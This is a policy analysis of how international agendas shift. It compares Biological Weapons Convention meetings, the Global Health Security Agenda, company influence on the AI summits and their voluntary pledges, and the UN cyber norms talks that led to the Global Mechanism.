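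Some delegates have privately suggested moving the work to another forum if the talks fail. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. The Protocol has no article on cooperation, so governments could improve investigations of alleged attacks without also having to design a mechanism for technology and aid.

### Did the added topics replace verification?

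On one reading, the yearly meetings replaced the work that mattered. Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher on chemical and biological weapons, recalled in a reply to Kelle that he had repeatedly called the first round *Beschäftigungstherapie* (occupational therapy). Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades, and members shelved useful texts they had nearly finished in 2001.

On the other reading, the meetings achieved what they could while verification was impossible. Kelle found that governments' presentations on their own laws made their conduct easier to judge. Amelia Broodryk, then a researcher at a South African institute, wrote that the supposedly less contentious subjects were "precisely the issues that are most relevant for the developing world". Zanders himself was more positive by 2011 because the second round of meetings had brought in health bodies, Interpol, companies and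 research institutes.

The meetings displaced work on verification only if governments would otherwise have done that work, and there is little sign that they would have. The United States wanted no meetings before 2006, and under the consensus rule nobody could negotiate a protocol through the treaty against its wishes. According to a later article from the Acronym Institute, which covered disarmament diplomacy, the most important feature of the new process was that it kept the United States inside a multilateral framework. Supporters of verification did not forget about it either. In 2002 the non-aligned countries stated that members would eventually have to deal with all the connected elements of the treaty, and they helped prevent the formal end of the Ad Hoc Group's mandate.

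The benefits are harder to credit to the meetings. Many countries passed laws against biological weapons after 2003, but in April 2004 UN Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to do so. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments also strengthened disease surveillance and rewrote the World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks. The meetings may have helped officials carry out these duties, but they did not create them.

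Progress has been modest, from a low base. In 2001, about 40 of the convention's little over 140 members submitted a yearly declaration. Roughly 100 of nearly 190 do so now, a rise from under a third to a little over half. No official body grades members' laws, so there is no equivalent figure for those, but gaps clearly remain. *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), reports that several African members have asked for help with domestic implementation. In March 2026 Canada began a three-year, $4.5 million project on legal assistance and training for declarations in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026).

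Members have spent very little on the convention itself. It costs them roughly $2 million a year, and its support unit grew from three staff to four after the 2022 conference. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €70 million. Governments spent twenty years discussing topics they could agree on without building an institution, though the two proposed mechanisms would begin to build one.

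It is also doubtful that the meetings built up much trust or expertise. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works in other treaties. CBW Events estimated that, by February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the delegates in the room had been through that training, because foreign ministries rotate their staff. The meetings did keep specialists outside government in contact and provided a yearly occasion to raise neglected questions. Both probably made it easier to set up the working group once American policy changed, though that change had other causes.

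The record therefore somewhat favors the second reading. The United States had already pushed verification out before the other topics were added, and those topics preserved a forum to which verification could return. They also create problems that neither reading accounted for in 2002. Verification came back as part of a package, so a dispute about sanctions or the financing of aid can now stop an agreement on it. The added topics also strain small delegations, several of which had only one person to follow five negotiating groups in August.

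### An agenda that was broad by design

The Global Health Security Agenda is a useful comparison because its founders chose a broad scope at the start, when they had no deadlock to escape. The United States launched it in February 2014 with about 30 countries and the main international health bodies. It aimed to help countries prevent, detect and respond to natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks of infectious disease. Members could choose among 11 areas of work, such as vaccination, laboratories, disease reporting and emergency centres.

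This breadth attracted money and members quickly. The United States pledged more than $1 billion to help partner countries, several hundred times the present annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2015 the G7 promised to help at least 60 countries, and the membership has since passed 70. This growth was partly due to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which broke out weeks after the launch, and partly to the design, since a health minister with no interest in weapons could join to get better laboratories.

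Deliberate threats received a small share of this effort. One of the 11 areas covered the safety and security of dangerous pathogens, and another linked health officials with the police to respond to suspected attacks. Since 2016 more than 100 countries have volunteered for outside evaluations of their health defences, and these evaluations score both subjects. Progress on both has been slow. The first Global Health Security Index, which American and British researchers published in 2019, placed about four-fifths of countries in its lowest tier for biosecurity.

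The agenda also does not address whether governments are making weapons, and its founders never intended it to. Better surveillance, one of the alternatives Mahley offered in 2001, would shorten an epidemic after an attack and might make an attack less attractive. But other countries could not use it to find out whether a state has a weapons programme. Health officials and donors made progress without raising that question, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention still need each other's consent to answer it.

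## What do companies add to an agenda, and what do they keep off it?

Companies cannot vote on a summit declaration, but they have a large stake in what governments write. AI developers would have to carry out most of the measures that a summit might demand against severe risks. Drug makers would have had to admit visitors under the biological weapons protocol, and software firms have to repair their products after states exploit them in attacks. A company may want a new topic on the agenda, or it may leave the topics alone and try to soften what the final text requires. Counting a summit's themes would not detect that softening.

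The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended both the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the New Delhi summit in 2026. Governments warned of catastrophic harm in the Bletchley declaration but left severe risks out of the New Delhi one, so the companies' attendance alone doesn't show whether they influenced either declaration.

### Five channels and the evidence each would leave

| Channel | What a company can do | What would show influence |
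|---|---|---|
| Seats at the table | Speak in closed sessions and preparatory groups | Minutes or earlier agendas in which a topic appears or vanishes after a company asked |
| Drafting of voluntary pledges | Propose or strike out wording before it signs | Successive drafts that record who wanted each change |
| Sponsorship | Pay for part of the event | Contracts, and a programme that changed after the payment |
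| Side events | Promote a topic around the main meeting | The same topic or wording in a later official text |
| Pressure on home governments | Lobby officials before they negotiate | Letters and meetings, then a change of position that the government's other motives do not explain |

Hosts do not routinely publish drafts, minutes or sponsorship contracts, so most of the evidence of how companies influence the agenda is missing for the AI summits. There is more evidence about who gets access. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, wrote a month before the New Delhi summit that hosts had consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present.

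India also planned an expo with more than 300 exhibitors alongside its summit, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME, thought the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. But exhibitors had customers to meet whatever the governments wrote, so the expo is not evidence that anyone's payment changed the declaration.

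The evidence that companies influenced the declaration through side events is mixed. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, held an official side event with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, it said that the declaration's emphasis on real-world usage data reflected its own recommendations. The match may reflect company influence, but organisations like to claim credit, and Indian officials had their own reasons to want the data.

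At another side event, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and a US government standards centre discussed how to apply safety practices across countries with different rules, according to New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*. The governments' declaration includes nothing from that discussion.

### The pledges of Seoul and New Delhi

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that he introduced "two significant commitments" but read out four, three of which were versions of the same promise about languages.

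Thirteen developers signed, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
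| Signatories at launch | 16 companies | 13 companies |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |
| Main duties | Assess risks throughout a model's life, define intolerable levels of risk, publish a safety framework | Publish anonymous, aggregated findings on use; strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures |
| Duty to hold back a model | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None |
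| Deadline | Paris summit, for the framework | Next summit, for the usage findings |
| Who sets the standard | Each company sets its own thresholds | Each company chooses its own tools and methods |

The important difference is that the Seoul promise could require a company to hold back a model, whereas no result from a usage study or a language test would oblige a New Delhi signatory to do anything. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, called the New Delhi pledges "fairly mild" and a retreat from Seoul, and noted that several companies had still not published the frameworks they promised there. Perrigo found that the New Delhi pledges did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

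Anthropic had been publishing studies of how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. By the test of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, these two companies promised little in the usage pledge because they were already doing roughly the same, while companies that had published less took on more. According to The Asia Group, signatories can report progress through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of a G7 process.

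The language pledge also suited the companies' commercial plans. In the same week, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT across Tata's subsidiaries, and Anthropic announced its first Indian office and a partnership with Infosys. A company that sells a chatbot in India needs to know whether it works in Indian languages. AI Now had asked beforehand whether attention to linguistic diversity would support local alternatives or help the dominant products reach more people.

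But commercial interest only partly explains the pledge. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, credited it to years of work by language researchers and civil society groups. They also warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many existing tests are translations from English, so a health test might contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India. They wanted independent researchers to run tests too, and companies to publish detailed results.

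The New Delhi pledge could be useful against severe risks if companies chose to apply it that way. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In July 2026, five months after the pledge, the Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) linked it to tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum made the link to these dangers itself, and nothing in the pledge's reported wording requires it.

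It is unclear who wrote the pledges. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, from an Indian think tank, reports that the Indian government drew them up and the companies endorsed them. Vaishnaw said the companies had "come together" to make them. The Seoul pledges are just as hard to attribute. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the document as a private company's proposal but summarises it as an announcement on behalf of the British and South Korean governments. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether India never asked for promises on severe risks or asked and the companies refused.

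### Did industry approve the agenda?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, dismissed the New Delhi Declaration as more generic voluntary promises. She told the news agency AFP that its agenda was "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public" (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). As evidence, she cited the United States signing this time after refusing to sign in Paris.

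The American signature is weak evidence for so strong a charge. It shows that the Trump administration found nothing to dislike in the text, and the administration's views on regulation are close to those of many AI companies. But China and Russia also signed, probably not to please American firms. A text that required so little would have attracted all three governments even without company influence.

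The charge is also not mainly about severe risks. AI Now had criticised the Bletchley and Seoul agreements for covering a narrow range of future dangers and including much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. In its view, companies could sign promises about hypothetical catastrophes and carry on as before. AI Now and critics who miss the Bletchley agenda therefore object to the New Delhi text for nearly opposite reasons, although both want enforceable promises.

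The organisers gave a different reason for their choice. Vaishnaw presented the usage pledge as a source of evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, and economic transformation". According to Global Government Forum, his ministry said the data would help governments plan for the benefits and risks of technological change. This is a serious reason, because companies hold the best records of what people do with their models, and a government planning training for a large workforce would otherwise rely on surveys that arrive late.

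That reason does not explain why the data had to be limited to the economy. The same records could show how often people use a model to write code and how often they ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen, and companies could publish both in aggregate. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the initiative preserves companies' flexibility over tools and evaluation methods, so a company can decide how much its findings reveal. The omission of data on dangerous uses is consistent with pressure from companies, but also with the host's decision to organise the whole summit around development.

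### When executives raised the severe risks themselves

Company leaders helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda. On 24 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed AI risks, including existential threats, with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June. This sequence does not prove that the executives caused the summit, since researchers outside the companies were giving the same warnings, but it is better evidence of company influence than anything public about the New Delhi summit.

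Company executives repeated the warnings in India. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. IAPS reported that he also proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. So the executives on stage went further on severe risks than the governments did in their text.

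Executives can talk about a danger without committing their companies to anything. According to Perrigo, the executives at the summit were "in dealmaking mode" and spent most of their speeches on India's potential. Their companies had just signed pledges that did not mention superintelligence. An executive who thinks a danger is close could offer a stronger promise without waiting for a host to ask.

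Still, governments cannot make some promises without the companies' consent. Singh and colleagues report that companies at Bletchley agreed to let governments test new models before release, and developers made the Seoul pledges themselves.

A government can compel its own companies to act instead of seeking commitments from them at a summit. Days before the Bletchley summit, the White House issued an executive order requiring certain developers to disclose training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the legal route was no more durable than the voluntary one.

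### The drug industry and biological inspections

The best documented case of company influence comes from the talks on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies did not add new topics to the talks, but they wanted the protocol to demand less. Their trade association, PhRMA, whose members developed over 90 percent of the world's new medicines, said it supported a protocol in principle. But its members feared that inspectors would take trade secrets, particularly about the microbial strains they used.

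In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement in which Russia, Britain and the United States opened sites to one another. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made the pharmaceutical industry more suspicious of international inspections.

Seachrist, writing in the trade newspaper BioWorld, described a letter in which life science businesses opposed routine and random visits as useless for catching violators. They would accept extensive declarations and "challenge" inspections, which follow when one country accuses another of breaking the treaty. American companies also wanted a "green light" rule, under which an inspection could go ahead only if three-quarters of the governments voted for it. Other countries preferred a "red light" rule, under which three-quarters would have to vote to stop one. An inspection favoured by half the governments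 would go ahead only under the red light rule.

The letter is also evidence that the government was not simply following the industry. Its signatories complained that American officials had circulated a discussion paper that left companies open to two kinds of visit, and industry sources feared that this had weakened the US position. Some industry representatives later moved towards a compromise. In 2000 PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists wrote a joint paper on workable rules (made available by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016). They thought the chemical weapons treaty's rules could serve as a model. Visitors would negotiate access with the host country. The host could protect confidential information but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer questions another way.

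By 2001 the chairman's compromise text gave companies most of what they wanted. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg, a biologist who had campaigned for the protocol, pointed out that visitors could take no samples, that the host country would control access, and that countries would not have to declare most pharmaceutical plants. She considered the text less intrusive than the US Food and Drug Administration inspections that companies already accepted. The US government had insisted on several of these limits and then complained that the result was too weak to catch cheats.

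This is good evidence that the industry shaped what the protocol asked for. The evidence that it caused the American rejection is much weaker. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) reported that officials cited the industry in public, but the government also had its own defence research to protect, including secret work at the Pentagon and the CIA. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*, a later history of the talks, considers this motive clear.

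Rosenberg went further and accused officials of encouraging industry criticism and using it as "a shield for unstated government policy concerns". She was arguing for one side, but two facts support her. In September 2000 Donald Mahley, the negotiator who rejected the text ten months later, told Congress that experience with chemical inspections showed confidential information could be protected. And European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, worked with governments that supported the protocol. If fear for trade secrets had been decisive, it should have had a similar effect in Europe.

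The industry's objections may not have decided the outcome. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection, because some states had long wanted to weaken the convention. The chemical industry had set a more constructive example by helping to design the monitoring rules of the chemical weapons treaty. In 2004 CSIS asked more than a dozen senior people from drug and biotechnology companies to plan trial inspections of their own facilities, although by then there was no protocol to test.

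### Microsoft's campaign on cyber norms

Microsoft asked governments for stronger cyber security rules than they wanted. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty under which states would promise not to attack civilians, companies or critical infrastructure online in peacetime. States would also report software flaws to manufacturers instead of stockpiling them, and an independent organisation would investigate attacks and identify the states behind them.

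Three months later the WannaCry attack locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The attackers broke into Windows with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had since leaked. The attack supported Smith's argument. It also showed why Microsoft was making it, since a ban on governments hoarding flaws would spare the company a great deal of expense and embarrassment.

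No government put the treaty forward for negotiation. It would have constrained the states with the strongest cyber forces, and Western governments were wary of any new treaty because Russia and China had long wanted one on their own terms. Microsoft turned to promises that companies could make without governments. In April 2018 it and 33 other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they agreed to protect customers everywhere and not to help any government attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". Amazon, Apple and Google were not among them. More than 150 companies have since joined, but nobody audits them, and each company can decide for itself who counts as innocent.

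The French government then sponsored the idea. In November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration open to states, companies and civil society. Microsoft was among its most active backers. By late 2021 about 80 states and 700 companies supported it. The United States did not join until November 2021, and Russia and China did not sign.

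The Paris Call covered more than Smith's treaty but committed states to less. Its nine principles cover election interference, theft of intellectual property, the security of digital products and a ban on private companies hacking back at attackers. On critical infrastructure, supporters agreed to cooperate to prevent harmful attacks and recover from them, which is much weaker than promising not to carry them out. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to Microsoft, because France needed a text that dozens of governments would sign.

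Company interests can push severe risks up an agenda or weaken what a text says about them, depending largely on whom the text would restrict. Microsoft wanted strict rules in Smith's treaty, which would have restricted governments, while drug companies wanted visits to be rare under the biological protocol, which would have restricted them. The Seoul pledges did restrict the companies that signed them, but each company set its own limits.

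### The Swiss rule on sponsors

Switzerland has already set a rule for one of the five channels. Sponsors and other financial contributors will have no influence on the 2027 summit, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported. The federal government plans to cover the event's cost of about 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called the budget rather small. A small budget makes outside money more tempting, so the rule may matter in practice.

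Outsiders could check whether sponsors influence the agenda if organisers published each sponsor's name, the amount and date of the agreement, and the draft programme as it stood on that date. They could then easily spot sessions that were added soon after an agreement and relate to what the sponsor sells. The timing alone would not show that the sponsor prompted the session, because organisers also look for sponsors to fund sessions they have already planned.

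The rule leaves the other four channels open. A company that pays nothing can still comment on drafts, lobby its own government, or speak at the "Road to Geneva" consultations. To cover these channels, the organisers would have to publish the companies' submissions and each draft of the closing text.

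## Why did the UN talks on cyber norms keep almost the same agenda?

The first UN expert group on cyber security had 15 members when it met in 2004. Since 2019 all 193 member states have been able to take part in the talks. Governments still work through nearly the same headings that the experts had settled on by 2015, though they have added subjects under those headings and given some headings more weight. This suggests that newcomers do not always bring new topics, because if they did, this agenda should have grown more than most.

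### From 15 experts to every government

Russia introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 1998. The Assembly later set up six groups of governmental experts, which worked by consensus. Successful groups usually kept the dangers their predecessors had listed and added some of their own (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, *Existing and potential threats*, in UNIDIR's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, 2026).

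| Body | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
| Expert group, 2009–2010 | 15 | Report recommending talks on norms |
| Expert group, 2012–2013 | 15 | Report accepting that international law applies |
| Expert group, 2014–2015 | 20 | Report with 11 voluntary norms |
| Expert group, 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| Expert group, 2019–2021 | 25 | Report with guidance on the 11 norms |
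| Open working group, 2019–2021 | All UN members | Report reaffirming earlier results |
| Open working group, 2021–2025 | All UN members | Three yearly reports and a final one |
| Global Mechanism, from 2026 | All UN members | Permanent forum |

The fifth expert group broke down in 2017 over how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Governments then argued about who should take part in the talks, rather than taking up other subjects as members of the Biological Weapons Convention had done after their own deadlock. In 2018 the United States and its allies sponsored a resolution for a sixth expert group, and Russia sponsored one for a working group open to every member state. The General Assembly passed both, so two bodies discussed almost the same topics in parallel. Both reached consensus in 2021. A second open working group then ran until July 2025, when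 governments agreed to replace it with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

Fewer than half of the member states spoke at any one session of the second working group. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, counted 77 speakers at the first session, 88 at the last and 92 at the peak. Their counts exclude countries that relied on a regional group to speak for them. The number of African states that spoke rose notably, doubling in some sessions.

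### Five headings and eleven norms

The Global Mechanism works under five headings:

- existing and potential threats, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids
- rules, norms and principles of responsible behaviour by states
- international law, and how the UN Charter and other existing rules apply to cyber operations
- confidence-building measures, which make it less likely that governments misread one another
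- capacity building

Most of the agenda dates from 2010, when UN experts described the threats and recommended further talks on norms, confidence building and help for less developed countries. International law got its own heading in 2015, which made five topics. The open-ended working groups had a sixth, which forum should succeed them, but it lapsed once the permanent forum was set up.

The 11 norms of 2015 fall under the second heading. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should respond when a state whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help. They should also not harm one another's computer emergency teams, a rule that delegates to the London Process had discussed in The Hague earlier that year.

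One norm deals directly with the field's most severe risk: a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that damages critical infrastructure "contrary to its obligations under international law". The qualification limits the norm to what the law already forbids, and governments have not agreed in detail what that is. By October 2026 only 37 states had published a position on this, according to UNIDIR's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical. The norm may still be useful, because a government can cite it when it criticises an attack.

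### New threats under an old heading

The threats heading has changed the most. The 2010 experts wrote about terrorism, armed conflict, spying, attacks on critical infrastructure and tampering with supply chains. In 2013 the next group added the risk that a victim would blame the wrong state, and dangers linked to cloud computing. By 2021, after a year of the Covid-19 pandemic, governments were warning about threats to health systems, energy grids and water supplies, and about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

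Persi Paoli and colleagues divided the second working group's sessions into four cycles, each ending with a report. They used the record of states' speeches to track which topics gained prominence and which met resistance.

| Cycle | Topics that gained attention | Topics or proposals that met resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Critical infrastructure, ransomware, supply chains | Data security, a common glossary |
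| 2023 | AI, unequal national capacities | AI, a UN database of cyber threats |
| 2023–2024 | Elections, undersea cables, satellites, cryptocurrency theft | Cryptocurrency, a committee on help for victims |
| 2024–2025 | Ransomware against infrastructure, AI and quantum computing, armed conflict | Wording on blurred lines between states and criminals |

Delegates began discussing AI in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They warned that AI could help criminals write malicious software or spread false information. By the last cycle they were treating it as a neutral technology that attackers and defenders could both use. Ransomware stayed near the top of the agenda throughout. Data security barely rose, even though the working group's mandate named it.

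The researchers also found that the debate on threats narrowed over time. Delegates at first listed a wide range of dangers, but most later focused on a smaller set, centred on ransomware and critical infrastructure, and described specific incidents and technical weaknesses. They increasingly judged a threat by its effects and paid less attention to who was behind it. That let them discuss an attack on a hospital without first agreeing whether the attacker was a criminal or a state.

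But the written list of threats did not shrink. In the final report, UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the 16 paragraphs on threats cover subjects from military operations and undersea cables to deepfakes and the digital divide. Persi Paoli and colleagues call this section considerably more detailed than earlier ones. Their chart of how topics rose and fell ranks only nine themes, which they chose in advance and tracked by keyword, so it cannot show whether the total number of topics changed. The speeches they cite are better evidence, and they suggest that attention settled on a few threats while the text kept nearly everything that governments had managed to add.

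Cryptocurrency theft is one disputed topic that entered the talks. A UN report in March 2024 let some delegations link it to the development of weapons of mass destruction. North Korea, Russia and a group of states that Nicaragua spoke for objected that the subject was outside the scope of the talks. Governments included it anyway, but cautiously, saying by 2025 that such theft "could potentially impact" international peace and security.

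Proposals that might lead one government to accuse another did less well. Kenya suggested a voluntary UN database where states would share technical details of threats without naming culprits. Several delegations feared it would become political, and governments left it out of every report. They also avoided any wording on how to attribute an attack to a state, although delegates had raised the question repeatedly.

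Capacity building grew from one of five recommendations in 2010 to six of 18 in the final report of 2025, more than any other heading received. Delegates also raised it under the other headings. Soon after they agreed on a global directory of officials to contact in an emergency, for instance, they began to discuss how to train the people listed in it. Dominioni and Persi Paoli identified capacity building as one of the three topics raised most often across the agenda, along with critical infrastructure and the role of groups outside government.

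The talks widened through a shift of attention within the existing agenda, and the larger membership probably contributed to this. Developing countries often described cyber attacks as a threat to their economic plans as well as their security, and African states repeatedly connected such attacks with their ability to move services online. These concerns did not need a new heading because they fit under capacity building, which was already on the agenda. Capacity building may also have worked as a mild form of issue linkage, since a government with no cyber forces has more reason to attend talks on restraint if it can get training there.

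### What kept the headings in place

The chair of a UN cyber group cannot add a theme to the mandate, as the host of an AI summit can. The General Assembly's mandate for 2021 to 2025 covered norms, threats, international law, confidence building, capacity building and a future forum. It placed all of these in the context of international security, and delegates used that phrase to resist subjects they disliked.

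Different governments objected to different topics. Australia, the European Union and the Netherlands pointed out that another UN committee was already negotiating a treaty on cybercrime, while China and Russia argued that AI belonged to other UN processes. At the final session in July 2025, governments were still disputing how far the mandate covered cybercrime, disinformation and data, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Having other forums available made these objections easier to accept, because a government could decline to discuss cybercrime in these talks without seeming indifferent to it.

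The mandate was loose enough to let governments consider any state's proposals for ensuring security in the use of information technology. It still limited the agenda because every report needed consensus, so a state that could cite the mandate in an objection was hard to overrule. Objections could stall even a subject that the mandate named, such as data security. China had proposed international rules on data security, and Russia and Syria supported discussing them, but the European Union and Britain objected, and the group's first yearly report showed minimal progress on the subject.

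Each new mandate for the cyber talks largely repeated the last one, so governments spent their effort on what to write under each heading. Consensus alone would not have kept the agenda the same, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention also work by consensus and their agenda grew. They bargained over a new programme of topics every few years, which gave each government a chance to get its own subject included.

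Governments also left the agenda alone because they disagreed about whether new rules were needed. Western governments generally consider the 2015 norms and existing law sufficient and want states to carry them out, while Russia, Iran and their allies want new, legally binding rules. Each side fears that the other would gain from rewriting the agreed texts, so both defend them. Delegates spent much of the early sessions reaffirming earlier reports. By 2025 they had agreed on language that accommodated both positions, which stressed the existing norms, reaffirmed that governments could develop more, and noted that binding obligations were possible in future "if appropriate".

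States were just as cautious about the new forum's agenda. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the chair circulated a draft agenda built on the five headings. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Iran and Russia objected that one item did not precisely match a paragraph agreed in 2024. The European Union and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would itself reopen the deal. States did not adopt the agenda until July.

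### Ten years without a new norm

States have not agreed on a new norm since 2015. The mandate of the 2021–2025 group made developing norms further its priority, and several governments proposed additions, but in the final report states recorded only that they were still discussing them. States also did not finish a checklist of practical steps for following the existing 11 norms, and Digital Watch reported that many delegations were disappointed to see it left out of the final report. In *Global Cyber Security*, Meyer (2026), an adviser to the foundation ICT4Peace, wrote that new technology and rivalry between the great powers had outpaced the effort to set norms.

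The 2025 recommendations are modest. Under each of the five headings, governments agreed to continue discussions in the next forum, and eight of the 18 recommendations do little more than that. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) suggested the text could be seen as "the lowest common denominator". It criticised the chair for removing agreed language on the applicability of international law and a reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war.

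The published report only partly supports that complaint. In it, governments twice reaffirmed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace, and they quoted the 2021 experts on the law of armed conflict. But the report omits the Red Cross resolution and a planned thematic group on international law. European governments and the United States worried that such a group would give others a place to push for a treaty. African states had wanted the group and said that discussing the law would not commit anyone to a particular result.

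The need for consensus also affects outside experts, because any state can block an organisation from the Global Mechanism's formal meetings without giving a reason. The chair can then consult the objecting state for up to three months but cannot overrule it. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) reported in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that states had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in the first year, and that Russia alone had objected to 43. Those blocked include universities, security companies and research institutes. The organisations that Hakmeh and Kaspar work with were among them, so the two have a stake in the dispute, but nobody seems to contest the scale of the objections. One speaker at the July plenary put the number at more than 60, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

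Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the exclusions hurt poorer governments most, because rich ones can consult their own companies and pay for their own research. This is plausible, but it is too early to observe the effect. Some technical bodies were admitted, and ICANN and FIRST (a worldwide association of incident response teams) spoke in July. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations also spoke that month and called for binding agreements, as the Russian government does.

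Supporters of the objection rule say that governments adopted it by consensus and that it keeps the talks from becoming politicised. Neither argument explains why a state should be able to object without giving its reasons. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAIIS, calls the chair's wish to involve non-governmental organisations in the thematic groups "debatable".

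The talks as a whole are easier to defend. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the working group's step-by-step method with results that governments could reach without settling their deeper disputes. These include the contact directory, which opened in May 2024, and eight voluntary confidence-building measures. UNIDIR supported the working group and counts its own help among the reasons for the group's success, so its judgment is not independent. The results are still real, and the directory could help officials know whom to call in a crisis. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, a more independent analysis, calls it an achievement that governments agreed on a permanent body at all while other international processes were breaking down. It recommends judging the body on how well states apply the existing norms.

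The fixed agenda also kept the most severe risk, attacks on critical infrastructure, under discussion. The General Assembly mentioned the protection of infrastructure when it set up the first expert group in 2003, and delegates were still discussing it under several headings in 2025. No later host or chair could drop it. But the promise on infrastructure has not become stronger in a decade, and in the final report the same governments expressed serious concern about a rise in attacks. The stable agenda gave them no new reason to accept limits on their own operations.

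### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, with one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador is the first chair. The plenary of 20 to 24 July 2026 adopted agendas for both 2026 and 2027, so the headings are settled for two years.

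Governments set up the two thematic groups to allow more technical discussion than is possible in a plenary with a long list of speakers. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the group led by Australia and Egypt will first discuss emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the effects of new technology on it. The group led by Malaysia and the Netherlands will start with the basic capacities that countries need to protect that infrastructure and carry out the agreed norms. According to UNODA, both groups will meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, the same week as the last session of the biological weapons working group.

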